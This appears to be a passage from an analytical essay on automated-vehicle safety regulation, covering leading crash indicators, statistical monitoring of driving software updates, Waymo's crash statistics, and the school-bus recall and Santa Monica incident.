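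Another UN document on AI, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new system version that needs new validation and assessment. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer does the retesting and the authority audits it, but not if the authority has to approve each version itself. As a compromise, the authority could allow small updates after the manufacturer has rerun an agreed set of scenes, and review an update itself if any result gets worse by more than a stated amount. The authority would need to keep some scenes secret, or developers could tune the planner to the agreed set.

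The working group must decide by consensus, and under its terms of reference its proposals must be performance-based and technology-neutral. That makes a rule aimed only at end-to-end systems difficult to adopt. A requirement that any ADS record enough data to replay its decisions would fit the terms better. The group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to deliver its drafts by January 2029.

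### Signals before a crash

Once the cars are on the road, the company can check its safety case against how they drive. It can count crashes and injuries, and it can also track leading indicators, which are events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. Leading indicators matter because serious crashes are too rare to give a quick warning.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two leading indicators, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front) and time to collision (that gap divided by the closing speed). Researchers applied indicators of these kinds to SHRP2, a large US collection of recordings of people's everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

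The area under the curve is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The result of 0.883 is good but not enough for a reliable alarm. If the ratings in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags about 20% of normal driving. In a million stretches of driving, ten of which contain a crash, the company would get eight correct warnings and about 200,000 false ones.

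Such an indicator is more useful for spotting changes across a fleet. If the share of flagged driving rises from 20% to 23% after an update, something has changed, even if no single flag means much. The test also used human drivers, and an automated car may keep different distances and crash for different reasons, so the Commission's plan to extend the work to more data is necessary. Neither indicator covers Plan C well, because a car that passes a van with 0.4 m to spare may have an empty road in front of it.

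For the van, the company could track the clearance in each pass, the number of plans that the checker rejects and the time spent waiting on a clear road. All three vary with a non-deterministic planner, so the company has to decide beforehand how much variation is normal. A proposal for the UN guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes reportable performance problems as those that present an unreasonable risk "and/or are beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation".

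Suppose the safety case predicts that the planner will propose Plan C first at 5% of vans. Over 1,000 vans, the company should expect about 50 such proposals, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the proposals are independent from van to van. A count of 60 is within the normal range. A count of 80 is more than four standard deviations above the expected number and needs an explanation, even if the checker rejected all of those plans. A developer that never measured the planner's normal variation could not tell which of these counts was abnormal.

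Some failures affect many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service. Stopping was cautious for each car, but together they blocked streets that emergency vehicles might have needed. The European Commission has since proposed requiring manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

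### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most extensive comparison with human drivers. It covers about 271 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

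Readers can estimate the crash counts from the published percentages and differences. If a 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, then about 58 crashes were expected and about 3 occurred.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |

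These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact. Chance cannot explain reductions this large. An error in the benchmark could explain the whole reduction in airbag crashes only if the benchmark overstated the human rate more than fivefold.

An earlier analysis by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on 11 types of crash. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common for the cars, and those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less common. This is good evidence that the cars' overall safety record did not come from protecting passengers at the expense of people outside.

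The record has several limits. Waymo chooses the methods and does the calculations itself, although a scientific journal accepted the paper on the 56.7 million miles. Waymo says the human benchmark comes from surface streets. The benchmark describes average drivers, who are easier to beat than sober drivers in new cars. It would take 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than the US average of 2013, and the record is just short of that distance.

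Results for a single city are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 94% reduction in airbag crashes over 5.4 million miles. But a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 30% of the time. Having no such crashes would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet is safer.

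The total also combines many software versions. Waymo had reported about 221 million miles up to March 2026, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the next three months. At its average rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is about 0.5. If a new release doubled the rate, the expected number would rise to about one, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance. A doubling of airbag crashes, from about 15 to 30, would be noticeable. A company would therefore have to wait far too long to judge an update by serious injuries.

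### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such passes since the start of the school year. Several happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. The district reported more after the recall, and in January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

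The crash statistics did not reveal this fault because the cars did not hit anyone. Drivers may reasonably differ on whether to wait behind a van, but Texas law requires them all to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. A test can therefore use a single hard limit, and a planner that stops for most buses still fails it. The violations continued after an update, which suggests that the tests of that update did not cover enough of the ways a bus can appear on the road.

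Suppose a regulator took Waymo's whole fleet off the road until the school-bus fault was fixed, and people drove the same 51 million miles over three months instead. By Waymo's benchmark, they would have about 80 airbag crashes rather than the fleet's 15, or about five more every week. Unless the fault was causing comparable harm, a complete suspension would probably make the roads more dangerous.

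Waymo could have limited its service without stopping it entirely. The district asked it to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving, which would have removed much of the risk and affected only a small part of the service. A low average crash rate can justify keeping a fleet in service while engineers repair a fault, but it cannot justify leaving a known danger in place when a small restriction would reduce it.

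In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If the model is right, the car reacted better than a good driver would have from the same speed and position. The comparison doesn't account for how fast a careful driver would have been going past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the time of day.
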